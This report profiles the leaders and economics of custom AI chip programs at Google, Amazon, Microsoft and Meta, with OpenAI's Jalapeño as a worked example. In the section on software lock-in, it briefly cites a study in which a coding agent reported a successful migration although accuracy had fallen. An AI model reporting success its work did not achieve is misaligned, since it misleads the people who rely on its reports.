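# Who Leads the Custom AI Chip Programs at Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba and Baidu

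## Why these companies design their own AI chips, and who makes the decisions

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba and Baidu are hyperscalers, companies that run data centers on the largest scale for their own services, cloud customers, or both. All six design AI chips, partly to depend less on Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Google's chips are called TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), Amazon's are called Trainium, and Meta's are called MTIA.

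These chips are accelerators, which do the arithmetic of AI models much faster than a general-purpose processor can. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip with thousands of small multiplying units can do many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia and AMD sell a general type of accelerator, the GPU (graphics processing unit), to many buyers. A custom AI chip is an accelerator that a hyperscaler designs, alone or with a partner, primarily for its own data centers.

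Accelerators also have to get numbers to their multiplying units in time, so they carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. How much multiplying capacity and memory speed a chip needs depends on the task. Training sets a model's parameters from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. For inference with generative models, Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) ranks HBM speed above every other factor, and Meta doubled that speed from one chip generation to the next.

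### Price, the queue and software

Estimates of Nvidia's lead depend on what is counted. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates of around 80% of the market for high-end data center chips. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese survey of Nvidia's competitors, gives about 90% of accelerators, while Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives about three-fifths of AI computing power. The lowest figure is probably the most useful here, because a count of computing power can include chips that a hyperscaler makes for itself and never sells. It is also imprecise, since such estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a research group's database of them, converts each chip into equivalents of an older Nvidia model, and the high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end.

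The clearest part of these companies' dependence on Nvidia is the price they pay. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, so its products cost about $25 to make for every $100 in sales. The margin on the chip alone may be higher. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a chip-level margin of about 80% on the B200, a recent Nvidia GPU, and a price near $32,000. Epoch AI notes that its estimate leaves out research and software, so the difference between price and production cost is not all profit. A hyperscaler that designs its own chip can't save the full difference either, because the companies that help build the chip charge margins of their own.

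Large buyers also cannot be sure of getting all the Nvidia chips they want. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, more than half of its data center business. Huxiu reports that these customers are expanding their data centers faster than the supply of chips is growing, and each waits for a share of what Nvidia can make. Nvidia books its own suppliers far ahead, and its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. A hyperscaler with its own design can place its own orders with manufacturers, although it competes with Nvidia for much of the same factory capacity and memory. Alibaba and Baidu have a harder problem, since US rules bar the export of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs to China.

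Software lock-in, the difficulty of moving programs written for one maker's chips to another's, is also a factor. Nvidia's CUDA platform gives programmers a large stock of ready-made functions, and Koh points out that a firm that builds on it ties its whole codebase to Nvidia. Coding agents have made moving much easier. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code move ten research projects from Nvidia GPUs to Google's TPUs. Eight still met their original goal after the move, for $2 to $23 of agent use per project. Checking the migrated code was the hard part. Of 70 attempts to run it, 53 failed, 26 of them without raising an error. In one case, accuracy fell from 86.53% to 84.89% because a library handled one training step differently on four chips, but the agent reported success.

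*Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that when Meta's engineers moved 16 kernels (small programs that each carry out a single operation on an accelerator) from GPUs to MTIA, 11 ran well enough unchanged and five needed rewriting. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), an AI agent writing kernels for five non-Nvidia platforms used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens (units of text) as it did for Nvidia, and took up to twice as long. These results also suggest that lock-in now makes switching harder but doesn't prevent it, at least for a company that has the resources to verify the results. A cloud customer with years of CUDA code and no chip engineers is in a weaker position.

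### One chip from workload to data center

The unusually full public record of OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, shows the steps that any custom AI chip program goes through, although OpenAI is not one of the six companies in this report.

A company first chooses the workload its chip will run. OpenAI wanted a chip for inference with large language models and left training to other hardware. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) write in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that work began in mid-2024, when the company started hiring a team. They add that electricity limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does, so the designers aimed for the most output per watt.

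The next step is the architecture, which is the arrangement of computing cores, memory and the links between them. OpenAI's architects gave each group of cores fast access to its own slice of memory, which cuts the time data spends in transit. Architects compare candidate designs in simulation because the chip does not exist at this stage.

A design partner then turns the design into one that a factory can manufacture. OpenAI (2026) names Broadcom for this step and for networking, and the manufacturer Celestica for boards and racks. Broadcom saves time by reusing blocks of logic across its customers' chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

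Tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, came in November 2025. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 from the first hires. Either is fast, since Tom's Hardware gives one and a half to two years as typical for a design from scratch, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out.

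The factory belongs to TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips others design. TSMC makes the processor, and a further step, called packaging, joins it to the stacks of HBM. Failures at this step are expensive because a package that fails its test wastes working processors and memory. Epoch AI estimates that in Nvidia's B200, memory costs $2,900 and packaging $1,100, while the processor accounts for less than 15% of the total. Most of the cost of an accelerator of this kind is therefore for things other than the processor, which is the part the company's architects design.

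By late August 2026, OpenAI's engineers had spent about three months with working silicon. They had a corrected version with roughly 25% more performance per watt in production at the foundry, and they were still writing software. Some kernels run to about 3,000 lines of hand-tuned code, much of it written by the company's own coding agent. Shan and colleagues think this speed may end CUDA's advantage. That is a large claim to base on laboratory samples running a few models, and they say they have not seen the chip on their preferred, more realistic test.

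OpenAI said it would first deploy its chips at the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase over 2027, with most of the output late in the year. Even this very quick program will have taken about three years from the first hires to mass production.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Companies have to design AI chips for models that don't exist yet. Meta says that hardware often reaches production two years after the workload forecast behind it, and that workloads may have shifted substantially by then. Amazon puts the useful life of chips and servers at five to six years, so someone who fixes a design today has to guess what models will look like seven or eight years from now.

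Small design choices can depend on quite narrow guesses about which models a chip will run. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation study at Google of a TPU with 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as its predecessor. The extra memory helped "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts", but only when the model had fewer than 64 experts and had to answer within two seconds. If model designers move to more experts, the company has paid for memory that does little and that it cannot remove. According to the same paper, a company commits billions of dollars to a chip generation years before deploying it.

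A buyer of GPUs leaves much of this risk with Nvidia, which spreads it over many customers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that specialized chips have the advantage on stable, high-volume workloads, where their efficiency makes up for the loss of flexibility. Companies that design their own chips can also reduce the risk. Meta builds its chips from separate blocks that it can upgrade one at a time, keeps the same racks for several generations, and aims for a new chip roughly every six months. OpenAI made its Jalapeño chip general enough to run other companies' models. These approaches require extra design rounds or reduce efficiency on any one task.

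### The break-even sum

Whether a program pays comes down to four quantities. Let F be its fixed cost: salaries, design tools, the partner's engineering work, test chips, software. Let p be the price of an Nvidia chip, c the unit cost of the company's own chip, and r the work that the company's chip does relative to Nvidia's. Each chip then replaces r Nvidia chips, which saves r × p, and costs c. The program has paid for itself after

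F / (r × p − c) chips.

The figures in the table are invented, with F at $1 billion and c at $12,000 throughout.

| Nvidia's price (p) | Relative performance (r) | Saving per chip | Chips to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1.0 | $18,000 | about 56,000 |
| $30,000 | 0.6 | $6,000 | about 167,000 |
| $30,000 | 0.4 | $0 | never |
| $20,000 | 1.0 | $8,000 | 125,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.6 | $0 | never |

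A chip that is 40% slower needs three times the volume, not 40% more, because the whole loss comes out of a saving that was thin to begin with. The last two rows show Nvidia's possible answer. With a margin of about 75% it has room to cut its price, and a cut of a third would wipe out the case for the slower chip altogether. (The hyperscaler would still get cheaper GPUs out of it, which may be reason enough to keep a program going.)

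One billion dollars is a plausible estimate for F. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*, industry experts told Reuters that a single version of such a chip could cost as much as $500 million, and that software and supporting hardware might double that. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had spent more than $10 billion on its modern GPU designs by 2024. A hyperscaler that had to match that spending would need about 556,000 chips at r = 1, and it pays much of F again with each generation.

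The formula leaves out running costs, above all electricity. If power is a company's main limit, as it is at OpenAI, a chip that does more per watt can be worth having even if it saves nothing on the purchase. The formula also assumes that Nvidia's chips are available. If they aren't, the proper comparison is with the revenue the company loses while it waits, and even a mediocre chip may be a good choice.

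### Three kinds of leader

Different people control different terms of that sum. A senior executive, often the chief executive or the head of the cloud business, commits the money and decides how many chips to make. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made the case for Trainium in his 2026 letter to shareholders, writing that Amazon expects it, at scale, to save tens of billions of dollars of capital spending a year. The program head sets the schedule and chooses the suppliers, which largely determines c and when the chip arrives. The chief architect chooses the amount of on-chip memory, the number formats and the shape of the network. These choices determine what the chip does well, so the architect has the most influence on r. One person can hold two of these roles, especially in a young program.

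Press reports seldom distinguish among the several people who could reasonably be called the head of a chip program. OpenAI's program is an example. ComSoc Techblog's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024) listed Richard Ho, a former Google chip designer, as OpenAI's head of hardware engineering and as one of several engineers, including Thomas Norrie, who led the chip team. In June 2026 OpenAI described Ho as the leader of its hardware program, and in August Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) gave his title as vice president of hardware. But when Broadcom handed over the first chip, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, received it.

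A chip launches two years or more after the main design decisions, so the person who presents it may have inherited a design whose architect has since left for a competitor.

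## Who led the programs at Google and Amazon

### The first TPU

Google's engineers had discussed putting special chips in the company's data centers since 2006, but for years they saw little point because the few programs that could use such chips ran almost for free on spare capacity. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) write in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that a projection in 2013 changed the engineers' minds. It showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centers to run the neural networks that recognize speech, which would have been very expensive with conventional processors.

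Google therefore started an urgent project to build an inference chip, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. In the meantime, it bought GPUs for training. The team designed, verified, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months. OpenAI's quick program took about that long to get from its first hires to tape-out, although its chip is far more complicated.

The TPU team saved time by keeping the chip simple. It plugs into an ordinary server the way a GPU card does, and the server sends it instructions so it doesn't have to fetch its own. Control logic takes up only 2% of the chip. The designers also left out "sparsity" support, which lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, because adding it would have delayed deployment.

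Most of the work happens in a grid of 256 by 256 small units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit whole numbers and adds the result to a running sum. Training needs more precise numbers, but 8 bits are usually enough for inference and take much less energy and chip area. The model's parameters enter the grid from the top and wait there while the input data flows through from the left. Partial sums pass from unit to unit, so the chip seldom has to go back to its main on-chip memory, which would use far more power than the arithmetic does. The grid runs at 700 million cycles per second, and each unit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle:

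65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second.

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six applications that represented 95% of Google's inference demand. On average it was about 15 to 30 times faster than Nvidia's K80 GPU and an Intel server processor of the same period, and its operations per watt were about 30 to 80 times higher. Some of that advantage came from Google's circumstances. Because its users were waiting for answers, a GPU couldn't collect requests into the large batches that keep it busy. Google also ran the K80 without its boost mode, and ruled out a newer Nvidia design because it lacked the memory error protection Google required. The results are good evidence of Google's gains from the chip, but weaker evidence of how the two designs compare elsewhere. Slow memory held back the TPU on four of the six applications, and the team estimated that the K80's type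 of memory would have raised its speed advantage to between 30 and 50 times.

It is hard to say who deserves the most credit, because the paper has 76 authors and lists all but the first four (Norman Jouppi, Cliff Young, Nishant Patil and David Patterson) alphabetically. Jonathan Ross, Richard Ho and Thomas Norrie, who later worked with Ho on OpenAI's chip, are all in the alphabetical part. The author list shows that they contributed, but it doesn't identify a founder or a chief architect. Jouppi is still at Google. Google's *AI and Infrastructure featured leadership* gives his title as vice president and engineering fellow. It also names Maire Mahony, another of the 2017 authors, as a principal hardware engineer, and Uri Frank, who was not one of them, as a vice president of engineering. This leadership list is undated, but it must be from December 2025 or later, because it gives Amin Vahdat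 a title he received that month.

### Amin Vahdat

Vahdat, who now runs the organization that makes TPUs, is a specialist in networks. Google hired him from academia in 2010 to work on optical circuit switching, which routes data as light without converting it to electrical signals at every switch. He led the networking organization until 2019 and later ran Google's computing, storage and network infrastructure, according to the company's page *Amin Vahdat*.

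Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief of AI infrastructure buildout*, reported on December 10 that an internal memo named Vahdat chief technologist for AI infrastructure. The post made him one of 15 to 20 people who report directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In November 2026 he held the post as a senior vice president, responsible for custom chips, data centers, networks and the supply chain. His job is broader than a program head's, since his area also accounted for most of Google's capital expenditure, which was more than $90 billion in 2025.

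Vahdat's background in networks shows in how he measures success. He called a chip's peak speed a vanity metric in an interview with the investor Sonia Huang, according to 张's Chinese-language report *谷歌AI基建主管谈*. He prefers "goodput", the work a system completes, excluding anything it has to redo. When 100,000 accelerators work on one job, something is always broken, and a single failure can send all of them back to the last saved point. Optical switches help because they can replace a failed rack of TPUs with a spare within milliseconds, without anyone touching a cable.

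### Separate chips for training and inference

The first TPU did only inference, but Google later decided to use one chip for both training and inference. In April 2026 it announced two chips for the eighth generation, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google foresaw the growth in demand for inference several years earlier. He told Huang that a chip built for both tasks could not be ideal for either, and that once inference approached half of all computing, the gain from specializing outweighed the loss of flexibility.

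The 8t has more multiplying capacity and faster links to other chips. Google can join 9,600 of them into one system with nearly three times the computing performance of its predecessor. The 8i has faster memory and far more memory on the chip itself. Vahdat says that Google sized this on-chip memory for the "KV cache", the intermediate results that a model keeps for text it has already read so it doesn't have to recompute them. Google claims 80% more performance per dollar for the 8i than for the previous generation. Google's own simulation study suggests that the on-chip memory is still a gamble on what future models will look like.

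Each chip can still do the other's work, only less efficiently. Vahdat's reason is that hardware lasts about six years. If the 8i could not train models at all, Google would have to predict the demand for training and for inference separately over that whole period. Suppose that Google buys 50 chips of each kind, and that demand turns out to need 70 for inference and 30 for training. With chips that could do only one job, 20 training chips would stand idle while a fifth of all demand went unmet. If a training chip can do inference at, say, 70% of the specialized chip's speed, those 20 chips do the work of 14 and the shortfall drops to six. (The numbers are invented, and Vahdat doesn't say how large the loss of speed is.)

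Google also limits the damage from bad forecasts by working on five or six generations at once, from chips already in production to early concepts. For a chip still in design, Vahdat's team and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, try to predict model designs three to four years ahead and test candidate chips in simulation. Changes are much more disruptive just before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer, but Vahdat said Google would still halt a tape-out if DeepMind found a large enough improvement. He also said the two groups' leaders talk several times a week. An independent chip company would struggle to get such access to its customers' plans.

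### TPUs for outside customers

Google's cloud customers can rent TPUs, and some can now install them in their own data centers. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) counted nearly 100 TPU customers in November, including leading AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. He also announced two new systems. The 8i Max is for models that handle very long inputs, and the 8tx is for inference on confidential data, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

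Outside customers help Google break even on its chips, because it can spread the fixed cost of each design over more of them. They also make Google a direct competitor of Nvidia, which it was not when it made chips only for internal use. But Google has less freedom to change its chips to suit only its own Gemini models, and customers who have installed TPUs will expect support for years.

Google may also bring in AMD. Patrizio (2026), in *Reports*, describes industry reports from August that the two companies are working on a TPU with general-purpose processor cores in the same package. The main use would be reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and learns from the results. The accelerator runs the model, but an ordinary processor often runs the software that the model acts on, so data travels back and forth between them. Putting both in one package would shorten the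 distance. This fits with what Vahdat told Huang, that AI agents have sharply raised Google's need for ordinary processors as well as accelerators. The design is reportedly still in progress, and nobody has published figures for how much time it would save.

### Annapurna Labs

Amazon's program began with Annapurna Labs, an outside company that Nafea Bshara founded in Israel in 2011. His partners included Hrvoye (Billy) Bilic and Avigdor Willenz, who had earlier founded another chip-design company. GeekWire's *Inside the AI chip race* describes how Annapurna came to work with Amazon.

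In 2013 James Hamilton, a senior engineer at Amazon, wrote a six-page paper for Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, and Andy Jassy, who then ran its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Hamilton argued that AWS had to design its own chips because more of a server's functions were moving onto a single chip, and a company that bought that chip from someone else would lose control over its infrastructure and costs. A few weeks later he met Bshara at a Seattle restaurant, where Bshara showed him slides.

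Hamilton saw that Amazon could base the second generation of Nitro, a chip that handles background tasks in AWS servers, on Annapurna's designs. Amazon had adapted the first generation from another company's design. He also asked whether Annapurna could make a main server processor based on designs from Arm, whose technology was then mostly in phones. Bshara said the market wasn't ready. The two companies worked together on Nitro, and in 2015 Amazon bought Annapurna for a reported $350 million. Three years later, AWS launched Graviton, the Arm processor Hamilton had wanted.

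Hamilton persuaded Amazon's leaders and found the team, while Bshara's company designed the chips. Bshara was an AWS vice president and distinguished engineer in 2023, according to GeekWire. In November 2026, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026), he and Ron Diamant were leading the engineers who prepare Trainium for use outside Amazon's data centers.

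### From Nitro to Trainium

Peter DeSantis, the executive now in charge of Amazon's chips, gave his own account of this history at a conference in September 2026, which Amazon (2026) published as *Inside a decade of Amazon chip design, built workload by workload*. DeSantis said that each chip started with a problem customers brought to AWS. Many customers share one physical server through virtualization, software that divides it into separate virtual machines. Some wanted the performance of a whole machine, but no system shares caches and data connections perfectly. Nitro moved the virtualization work onto separate hardware.

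Around 2016, as general-purpose processors were improving more slowly each year, the team turned to Graviton. The team had years of data from running Amazon's own databases and web services, which DeSantis considers a much better guide to chip design than small benchmark tests. Cloud companies probably have a real advantage here because they can see how programs behave on a very large number of machines. But in his story of customer requests, DeSantis leaves out the paper in which Hamilton made a case about control and cost before Annapurna had designed anything for Amazon.

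The AI chips also show the limits of designing from existing workloads. DeSantis said Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, suited the models of 2018 to 2021, but large language models then needed something different. Amazon learned what they needed by working closely with major AI customers and doing more research of its own, which shaped Trainium2, Trainium3 and the plans for Trainium4. The hardest part is that the main constraint keeps changing from one workload to the next, between power, memory speed and memory capacity. Amazon has put much of its effort into memory speed and memory speed per dollar.

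Despite their name, Trainium chips now run most of the inference on Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to many AI models (Schultz, *How Amazon became one of the world’s top chip companies*). Like Vahdat, DeSantis expects inference to take up most AI computing, but he was more cautious about splitting up the product line. He said he didn't think Amazon would want a chip for every workload, though he expected more chips to suit specific ones. Amazon took a step toward such specialization in December 2026 with Trainium3SR, a system that relies on fast on-chip memory to produce answers with very little delay (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*).

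### Peter DeSantis and the plan to sell Trainium

In December 2025, the same month as Vahdat's promotion, Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS and into a new organization for AI models, chips and quantum computing, with DeSantis in charge. He reports to Jassy, now Amazon's chief executive, and not to the head of AWS. Xie and colleagues trace the decision to sell chips to outsiders back to this change, because Annapurna now has its own profit and loss account. This is plausible, since a chip group inside AWS would have had little reason to supply data centers that compete with AWS.

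Amazon reports that its chip business is growing quickly. *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia* (Erlichman, 2026) put the business's annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) above $20 billion in June 2026, and it was above $25 billion by the company's next earnings call. These figures include Graviton, so they overstate the size of the AI chip business. They are also hard to compare with Nvidia's sales, because Amazon has so far rented its chips to customers instead of selling them. Jassy has said that the business would bring in about $50 billion a year if it sold its chips, including to AWS. TechSpot's projection of $100 billion by late 2027 appears to start from that hypothetical figure.

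On that second-quarter call, Jassy first spoke of a "real chance" of selling Trainium to other data centers, Chen (2026) reported in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*. He confirmed the plan in October. TechSpot reports that Amazon will begin shipping Trainium in late 2027, at first as complete systems. Bshara and Diamant's engineers are testing it in buildings that AWS didn't design and with other companies' networking equipment, since a chip that has run only in its maker's racks may depend on them in ways nobody has noticed.

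TechSpot cites an estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 chip, against about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia GB200. At those prices, Trainium3 is better value if it does more than 38% to 47% as much work as the GB200, before counting electricity, networking and the cost of moving software. Xie and colleagues report that Trainium3 beats a newer Nvidia system on performance per dollar.

Moving software to Trainium is also getting easier. Schultz (2026) says in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* that programs written in PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, can now run on Trainium after a single configuration change. That is Amazon's own description, and programs that run may not run efficiently. Large customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI control the chip in much finer detail because, according to Diamant, they will put a lot of engineering effort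 into the last 5% of performance. A small company called Reactor started moving a model to Trainium in March 2026, before the new tool was out. The move took a couple of months, with help from Amazon employees and many AI agents, and Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

DeSantis expects supply to be the biggest problem. TSMC has limited capacity, and AWS can't rent out any chip that Amazon sells.

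### Both companies still buy from Nvidia

*Amazon Plans to Rival Nvidia With Its Own AI Chips* describes AWS and Google's cloud business as two of Nvidia's biggest customers, both eager to rely on it less. Google has gone further in reducing that reliance. According to Ars Technica's *Google unveils two new TPUs designed for the "agentic era"* (2026), most of Google's cloud AI infrastructure uses TPUs, while most other companies that build AI models buy every Nvidia accelerator they can get. Google still offers Nvidia's chips to customers who want them. Vahdat and Nvidia's Huang discussed a cluster of Vera Rubin systems that Google had delivered to Ineffable Intelligence, a startup in which Nvidia has invested. The cluster was only a few racks, so it is little indication of how much Nvidia hardware Google buys in total.

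In 2023, Amazon's Jassy said the company was developing Trainium partly because there had been "only one viable option in the market" for AI chips and supply was scarce. On the same call, he praised customers' use of Nvidia's H100 GPUs on AWS. In October 2026, he focused more on cost, saying that owning the chip gives AWS "structural cost advantages" over its competitors (quoted in Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

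These aims don't require either company to stop buying from Nvidia. Hamilton wanted control over the infrastructure, Jassy wants a second source of supply and lower costs, and Vahdat wants more useful work from each unit of electricity. Demand also makes a complete switch unlikely for now. Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast as it arrived. The figure doesn't separate Trainium from Nvidia's chips. While customers want more computing power than AWS can install, Amazon probably adds Trainium chips alongside Nvidia's more often than in place of them.

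## Who led the programs at Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba and Baidu

### Rani Borkar and the first Maia

Microsoft started its AI chip program years after Google and Amazon. Its chips are called Maia, and Rani Borkar, who runs the hardware group of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, is responsible for them. According to Applied Materials, a chip equipment maker where she is a board member, Borkar spent 27 years at Intel and about a year at IBM before joining Microsoft in 2017 to manage cloud capacity and supply. She took over Azure's hardware in June 2019.

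Work on an AI chip code-named Athena reportedly began the same year. DatacenterDynamics describes it as a chip for training large language models, which a small group of Microsoft and OpenAI employees tested while Microsoft was rationing scarce Nvidia GPUs among its own teams. The dates are consistent with Borkar having started the program but don't prove it. SEMICON Taiwan's *Ms. Rani Borkar*, a speaker's biography for a trade event in September 2026, credits her with building Microsoft's whole range of custom chips, including an ordinary server processor called Cobalt.

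Microsoft announced the first chip, Maia 100, in November 2023. Brian Harry, a senior engineer, then led the Maia team and worked under Borkar, the head of Azure hardware. Borkar worked under Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business. Guthrie said the company wanted to get more performance from every layer of its systems, diversify its supply chain and give customers a choice. Microsoft planned to use the chips for its own subscription software and in Azure, not to sell them, according to Reuters' *Microsoft introduces its own chips for AI, with eye on cost* (2023).

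Maia 100 didn't fit well in Microsoft's existing data centers. Its server boards needed wider racks than the company had, so engineers designed new ones. The data centers also lacked large liquid chillers, so each rack got a cooling unit beside it that worked like a car radiator. Microsoft presented this as a benefit of designing the whole system together. But it also meant that technicians had to install and repair Maia servers differently from others, a problem the next chip avoided.

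### The delay and Maia 200

The second chip, code-named Braga, was due to enter mass production in 2025. By June of that year it had been delayed by at least six months, and people involved expected it to fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). According to TechSpot, the reported causes include OpenAI's requests for new features late in development, which made the design unstable in simulation. Pressure to meet the deadline then drove people away, and some teams lost up to a fifth of their members.

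Google's chip designers are also open to late changes from DeepMind, but Google owns DeepMind. OpenAI was Microsoft's partner, with its own interests and, from mid-2024, its own chip in development. Microsoft also lost at least one senior chip executive to a competitor. Rehan Sheikh, who had led the launch of Maia 100 and Cobalt, left to run chip technology and manufacturing at Google Cloud, according to CRN's *Microsoft VP Of Silicon Engineering Jumps To Google Cloud*.

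Microsoft released Braga as Maia 200 in January 2026. In *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (2026), Saurabh Dighe, who heads systems and architecture, and Artour Levin, who heads AI silicon engineering, call it Microsoft's first chip optimized specifically for inference, a clear change from Athena's original purpose. To suit inference, Maia 200 handles 4-bit numbers, which can represent only 16 different values, eight times as fast as the 16-bit numbers that engineers commonly use in training.

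The chip has 216 gigabytes of HBM and 272 megabytes of much faster memory on the processor itself. Software controls what goes into the fast memory, so programmers can make sure the most frequently used data stays there, but this takes more work to program. Chips connect directly to each other in groups of four, without a switch, because chips that split up a single calculation exchange the most data.

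Maia 200 also uses the same standard racks and power supply as Azure's GPU systems, and it can run in air-cooled buildings. Dighe and Levin claim it delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware Microsoft had at the time. That gain is useful, but smaller than one might expect from the gap between Nvidia's prices and its production costs.

Deployment started in Iowa, with Phoenix next, but Bloomberg could not establish when Azure customers would be able to use the chip (*Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia*, 2026). By October the chip was in data centers in the United States, Europe and Australia and was running Microsoft's Copilot assistant. McCallion's *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot and Foundry, Azure's service for businesses that build on AI models, would follow by the end of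 the year. Dighe and Levin had named Foundry in January as one of the two services the chip would power, so this part of the rollout took most of a year.

### Maia 300 and the tokens-per-watt claim

On October 12, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced what he called the company's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon". Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants Maia to become the main system for running AI models across its products, with deployments of several gigawatts starting in 2027. Borkar and Dighe (2026) presented the chip for this, Maia 300, the same day in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*.

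*Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Maia 300 has 2.5 times the memory speed of Maia 200 but at most 36% more computing performance. Memory speed matters because of how a language model runs. It first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then produces its answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each new token, so its multiplying units spend much of this second phase waiting. Microsoft can also assign separate groups of chips to the two phases and change the proportions, with more chips on the first phase for a service that reads long documents and more on the second for a chat service.

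Microsoft says a full rack will produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack, with more than 2.5 times the performance per watt. If both figures describe the same workload, the new rack draws up to 2.8 times as much power. It holds twice as many chips, so each chip would produce up to about 3.5 times as many tokens.

Microsoft claims that Maia 300 will deliver 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, thinks this probably refers to Nvidia. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned the measure. The same hardware can score very differently depending on how long users are allowed to wait. A chip that answers 100 requests together fetches the model's parameters once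 for all of them, so it uses much less energy per token than a chip that answers ten together, but each user waits longer. The size of the model and the number format also affect the score.

Deutscher notes that Maia 300 has as much HBM as Nvidia's Rubin GPU but about 20% less memory speed. If output depended on memory speed alone, Maia 300 would produce 0.8 times as many tokens as Rubin, so it would have to use only about 57% of the power (0.8 / 1.4) to achieve the claimed 40% lead in tokens per watt. Microsoft's designers try to reduce how much data the chip fetches from memory by keeping data on the processor where they can and storing numbers in very compact formats. That could work, but Maia 300 won't be in production until 2027, so the 40% is a forecast. Nadella's figure for Maia 200, up to 1.7 times more tokens per watt in Teams and Copilot, comes from chips in use, but it is a best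 case.

In September, Borkar urged the industry to judge infrastructure by how efficiently it turns its resources into useful intelligence, according to Microsoft's *The New Imperative for AI Infrastructure* (2026). This measure is broader than tokens per watt. It is close to Vahdat's "goodput" at Google and equally hard for an outsider to check.

### How many chips Microsoft needs

In August, before the announcement, The Next Web's *Microsoft is ordering 300,000+ Maia 300 AI chips from TSMC* (2026) described talks about manufacturing capacity for delivery in 2027, with a longer-term goal of more than a million chips. Despite its headline, the article reported no signed order. In a quote carried by the news aggregator AskFuzz, Andrew Wall, the general manager of Azure Maia, told Reuters that the reported figures "don't reflect the scale of our programme", but he gave none of his own.

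The power figures make it possible to compare these numbers with Nadella's plan. A rack of 96 chips draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.74 kilowatts per chip including everything else in the rack:

300,000 × 1.74 kilowatts ≈ 0.52 gigawatts.

Two gigawatts would take about 1.15 million chips, so either Wall is right that the reported order is too low, or Microsoft will need several years to reach "multi-gigawatt" scale. Maia 200 chips also count toward the total, but each uses less power. The Next Web adds that TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging is tight through 2027, so Microsoft may not get the chips it wants even if it has the money.

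Peddie notes that Microsoft hasn't said what share of its AI work will run on Maia and has named no outside customers. The plan to make Maia the primary system covers inference for Microsoft's own products, but not training or much of the computing that Azure customers rent. As the first Maia 200 chips went into service, Nadella said Microsoft would keep buying from Nvidia and AMD, according to Inside Telecom's *Microsoft Launches Maia 200 Chips to Cut Costs*.

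### Meta's move from ranking to generative AI

Meta has no cloud business comparable to Azure, so it designed its chips for its own applications from the start. Its engineers designed the first version of the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) in 2020 to run inference for ranking models, which choose the posts and advertisements each user sees.

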